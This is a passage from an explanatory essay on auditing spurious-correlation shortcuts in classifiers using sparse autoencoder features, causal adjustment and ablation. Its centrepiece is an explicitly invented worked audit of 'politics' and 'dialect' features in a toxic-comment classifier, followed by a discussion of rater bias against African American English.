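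Removing a feature may not help, even if it has been correctly identified as a shortcut. Dekkers and colleagues note that obesity probably raises the risk of several cancers, but that losing weight may not lower it, because the damage may already have occurred. After one shortcut is removed, a network may use another, as the knee X-ray networks of Koback and colleagues did.

The method of removal matters too. Ravuru and Srivastava used LEACE, which erases directions from the activations, to try to remove the patterns that BERT relied on. This lowered accuracy on ordinary test data by about 15 percentage points. Another method, which reweighted the training examples and corrected for the patterns, lowered it by at most 1.2 points and raised accuracy by 12.6 points on a test designed so that such shortcuts fail.

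A separate experiment on toxic comments compared two lists of suspected shortcuts, one from the full procedure and one from simple word statistics, using the same correction method for both. The classifier corrected with the full procedure's list made fewer mistakes on harmless comments that mentioned demographic groups, but it missed more toxic comments about those groups. Whether that is an improvement depends on which mistake does more harm.

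### Is better performance enough?

A pragmatic auditor might skip much of this and consider a flag justified if acting on it improves performance on data held out from training. Joshi and colleagues discuss a broader version of this view, in which researchers judge interpretability methods by their success on measurable tasks chosen to represent an ultimate goal. This approach prevents researchers from relying on scores that may have little to do with the goal, such as how well an SAE reconstructs activations. A hospital may also care more about whether a classifier works for its patients than about whether an auditor has correctly described feature 8510.

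But held-out data often come from the same source as the training data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that validation and test sets often contain the same spurious correlations, so a model that relies on them will still score well. Removing a real shortcut could then lower the score, and the pragmatic rule would reject a correct flag. In the toxic-comment experiment, for example, a correction lowered BERT's average accuracy from 92.6% to 91.0%, even though it raised accuracy in the worst group from 59.0% to 71.8%.

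A pragmatist could respond by using better held-out data, such as images from a hospital where the token is unrelated to pneumonia. This is a much stronger test, but a model that succeeds at one new hospital may still fail at the next. Joshi and colleagues mention model edits that stop working when someone rephrases the prompt, and SAE-based probes that fail on new kinds of data. They argue that success on a test task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on that task but fail elsewhere. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar standard to gender bias in translation. To claim that a model chose a masculine word because the text referred to a doctor, researchers need an interpretation that stays reliable on data unlike the training data.

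Lan and colleagues add that someone has to define what "works" means and check that the benchmark represents how people will use the model. If it does, an improvement can justify the edit without showing why the edit helped. Ablating a token feature might help at a new hospital because it removes a shortcut, or because it makes an overconfident classifier more cautious about every diagnosis. To distinguish these explanations, the auditor can ablate matched control features and measure performance at the same hospital. If the controls help just as much, the hospital may still want to keep the edit, but the improvement is no longer evidence that the token feature was a shortcut.

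## A worked audit of two flagged features

The example in this section and all its numbers are invented. A company uses a language model to flag toxic comments on two online forums, A and B. An auditor has 10,000 comments, of which the model flagged 2,000. An SAE trained on the model's activations has a feature named "politics" and another named "dialect", which responds to African American English. Both are active more often in flagged comments, and an analyst has called both spurious.

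Before looking at any results, the auditor decides that a change of less than 1 percentage point in the share of comments flagged is too small to matter.

### The politics feature

Insults and politics are both more common in forum A than in forum B, so the forum is an obvious candidate for a common cause.

| Forum | Flagged, politics feature active | Flagged, politics feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
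| A | 1,080 of 3,000 (36%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |
| B | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 500 of 5,000 (10%) |
| Both | 1,200 of 4,000 (30%) | 800 of 6,000 (13.3%) |

The crude ratio is 30/13.3 = 2.25. To adjust for the forum, the auditor weights each forum's rates by its share of all the comments, which is 40% for A and 60% for B:

feature active: 0.4 × 36% + 0.6 × 12% = 21.6%

feature inactive: 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 10% = 18%.

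The ratio falls to 1.2, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.09 to 1.32. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) applies the same formula to clinical notes from two sources and treats the source as the only confounder.

The E-value for 1.2 is 1.2 + √(1.2 × 0.2) = 1.69, and for the lower confidence limit it is 1.4. VanderWeele and Mathur suggest comparing an E-value with the strength of the measured confounders. Here, the model flags comments in forum A at three times the rate in forum B, whether or not the feature is active. Forum A also supplies 75% of the comments with the feature active but 16.7% of the others, a ratio of 4.5. A hidden confounder much weaker than the forum could therefore explain the remaining association. VanderWeele and Ding calculated similar E-values, 1.8 and 1.4, for a link between breastfeeding and childhood leukaemia,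 and thought a confounder strong enough to make that link non-significant was quite plausible.

Arguments are one possible confounder, because people who argue about politics also insult each other and quote each other's comments when they reply. The auditor therefore uses a feature for quotation markup as a negative control. This feature has no effect on the output in this example, which a real auditor could check by ablation, but arguments confound it in the same way as they confound politics. The auditor decides in advance to count a ratio between 0.95 and 1.05 as null. After adjustment for the forum, the ratio for quotation markup is 1.15, so some confounding remains within the forums.

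Dividing 1.2 by 1.15 gives 1.04, but this is an unreliable estimate of the effect of politics. Sanderson, Macdonald-Wallis and Davey Smith (2017) explain why in *Negative control exposure studies in the presence of measurement error*. In one of their simulations, neither the exposure nor the control affected the outcome, and confounding gave both the same estimate, 0.140. When 10% of the control's values were wrong, its estimate fell to 0.093, so subtracting it from the exposure's estimate left a false effect of 0.046. The two features here probably also differ in how accurately they track what they are named after, because quotation markup is easier to detect than politics.

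Ablation gives a much clearer answer. If the ratio of 1.2 were entirely caused by the feature, ablating it would lower the flagging rate from 36% to 30% in forum A and from 12% to 10% in forum B. Across the 4,000 comments with the feature active, that would remove 200 flags and lower the overall rate by 5 percentage points. The measured drop is 0.2 points, or 8 flags.

The auditor also ablates 20 matched control features, one at a time, and the average fall is also 0.2 points. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) gives an example of a real effect. Ablating nine features that seemed to matter for a task lowered a model's accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating 20 sets of matched controls, one set at a time, left it at 93.6% on average. Bal uses a related measure, dividing the fall in the intended output by the average change in the other outputs, and treats a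 value near 1 as indistinguishable from general damage. For politics, the ratio of target to control is 0.2/0.2 = 1.

The model might still use politics through many features at once. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that suppressing any one of eight selected features never changed a classifier's prediction, although blurring parts of the image affected its output much more. The auditor therefore has a language model rewrite the 4,000 comments to be about sport or television, keeping any insults. The flagging rate falls by 0.3 points. The confidence intervals for the ablation and the rewriting both lie well within 1 point of zero.

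The auditor then checks the next month's comments and finds the crude association again, with a ratio of 2.1. The auditor also trains a copy of the model on comments where politics perfectly predicts the toxic label. Ablation lowers this copy's flagging rate by 9 points and rewriting lowers it by 12, so both tests can detect such a shortcut.

The verdict is a confounded association that the model does not appreciably use. The model flags insults, and insults are common where people discuss politics. The association may be only partly confounded, because political topics could also provoke arguments that lead to insults. Arguments would then be a mediator between politics and insults, and part of the association would be causal, although the model would still not be using politics.

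### The dialect feature

The flag on the dialect feature resembles real findings. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on a widely used set of tweets. Among tweets that raters had not labelled offensive, it classified as offensive 46.3% of those in African American English and 9.0% of those in English associated with white speakers. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found a similar bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

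| Forum | Flagged, dialect feature active | Flagged, dialect feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| A | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 900 of 3,000 (30%) |
| B | 150 of 1,000 (15%) | 470 of 5,000 (9.4%) |
| Both | 630 of 2,000 (31.5%) | 1,370 of 8,000 (17.1%) |

The crude ratio is 1.84. Adjusting for the forum gives rates of 28.2% and 17.6%, a ratio of 1.6 (confidence interval 1.48 to 1.73). The E-value is 2.58, higher than for politics, but a hidden confounder as strong as the forum was in the politics analysis could still explain the whole association.

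Ablating the feature lowers the flagging rate on the 2,000 dialect comments by 5 points (4 to 6), from 31.5% to 26.5%. Ablating matched controls lowers it by 0.3 points, so the target feature's effect is about 17 times as large. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) makes this comparison stricter by measuring the controls at the same positions in the text and by comparing weakly and strongly active features separately. The auditor does the same, and the difference persists in every group.

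Next, the auditor changes the dialect of the text. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) translated 4,616 image-generator prompts from standard American English into five dialects. They had another language model translate the prompts back to check that the meaning had survived. To separate the effect of dialect from the effect of unusual text in general, they also added typos to the original prompts until the text's embedding had shifted as far as it had with dialect. One safety filter wrongly blocked 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard English and 32.4% in African American English, but only about 8% in Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation tool missed more of the toxic prompts when they were in African American or Jamaican English. An auditor therefore can't assume whether a dialect will make a particular model flag more text or less.

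This audit edits comments the other way, from dialect to standard English, so typos would be a poor control. The auditor instead compares the rewrites with paraphrases that keep the dialect but shift the embedding equally far. Rewriting in standard English lowers the flagging rate by 6 points, and paraphrasing lowers it by 0.5. The dialect feature is almost inactive in the rewritten comments but remains active in the paraphrases, which supports its label. When the auditor rewrites the comments but holds the feature at its original values, the rate falls by only 1 point, so most of the effect passes through this feature.

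Rewriting can also change how toxic a comment is. When Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 of their automated edits, 94 had kept the correct label. The auditor therefore has people relabel the comments without knowing the model's decision, the original label or the purpose of the study. They label all 2,000 dialect comments and 1,000 other comments from each forum.

| Forum | Toxic, dialect comments | Toxic, other comments | Flagged, dialect comments | Flagged, other comments |
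|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28% | 28% | 48% | 30% |
| B | 8% | 8% | 15% | 9.4% |

After adjustment for the forum, the difference in toxicity is zero, with a confidence interval of about 2 points either way, and the difference in flagging is 10.6 points. A second group of raters labels 18% of the rewritten versions of the dialect comments as toxic, the same share as for the originals.

Across both forums, dialect comments are toxic slightly more often than others (18% against 15.5%), but only because a larger share of them comes from forum A. The association between dialect and toxicity is therefore spurious. Since the model relies on dialect, dialect is a real shortcut.

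The shortcut explains only part of the gap. If the adjusted ratio of 1.6 were due entirely to dialect, rewriting the comments would have removed 236 flags, or 11.8 points, about twice the observed fall. The rest of the gap may come from other cues, such as friendly swearing that the rewriting kept.

### Results that would reverse the verdicts

Each row below changes one result and leaves the others as they were.

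| Flag | Changed result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | Ablation lowers flagging by 5 points instead of 0.2, and controls still lower it by 0.2 | The model relies on the feature. Because rewriting the topic changes little, the feature probably responds to something other than politics. |
| Politics | Rewriting the topic lowers flagging by 5 points instead of 0.3 | The model uses politics, but through other features. |
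| Politics | Neither test detects the planted shortcut | Undetermined |
| Dialect | Raters call 12% of the rewritten comments toxic instead of 18% | The fall in flagging matches a fall in toxicity, so there is no longer good evidence of a shortcut. |
| Dialect | Ablating matched controls lowers flagging by 5 points instead of 0.3 | The model still uses dialect, but the ablation no longer ties this to the flagged feature. |

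The table omits the adjusted ratios because neither verdict depends on their exact size. If the ratio for politics had been 1.0 or 1.5, the ablation and rewriting would still show that the model hardly uses that feature. If the quotation-markup feature had shown no association, the auditor would have needed another explanation for the 1.2, but the verdict would be the same.

The dialect verdict would also stand if dialect comments were toxic more often than other comments. Dialect might then help the model predict toxicity, but a third factor could explain the link, and the model would still flag harmless comments because of their dialect. The verdict would be wrong only if the wording that the edit removes were toxic in itself.

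### What biased labels would leave unsettled

The raters know neither the model's decision nor the original label, but they can't be blinded to a comment's dialect. Sap and colleagues asked raters whether tweets could offend anyone, scoring "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. Tweets in African American English averaged 0.55, but only 0.44 when the instructions mentioned the dialect or the author's likely race. Changing the instructions could therefore create or remove a difference in rated toxicity between dialects.

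Choosing raters of different races may not be enough to prevent this. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), raters' race did not affect their ratings of posts in African American English, but those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call such posts racist. Sap and colleagues also suggest that some raters may respond differently to avoid seeming prejudiced. If the raters in the audit were biased against the dialect, equal ratings would mean that dialect comments are less toxic than the others, and the shortcut would do more harm than it appears to. If the raters were lenient, equal ratings could hide a real difference in toxicity.

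The second group of raters provides a partial check, because a bias against the dialect should have made them rate the originals as more toxic than the rewritten versions. But if they had, the auditor could not have told whether the wording was toxic or the raters were biased. Repeating the task after telling raters about the dialect might show that the gap depends on the instructions, but someone would still have to decide which instructions give the right answer. Sap and colleagues instead assumed that the average tweet is equally toxic across dialects, and noted that testing this would require a deep understanding of social norms about offensive language. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) adds that even recognising a dialect from text is difficult and disputed, so people who use the dialect should check the feature's name.

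The ablation and rewriting results don't depend on any toxicity labels, so biased raters can't change the finding that the model reacts to dialect. The labels do determine how many of the resulting flags count as mistakes, which matters when the company tries to correct the model. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a classifier to detect toxicity while discarding signs of African American English. It wrongly flagged far less text in that dialect, and its overall performance hardly changed. If the company tries the same method and scores the new model against its original labels, bias in those labels could make a real improvement look like a loss of accuracy.
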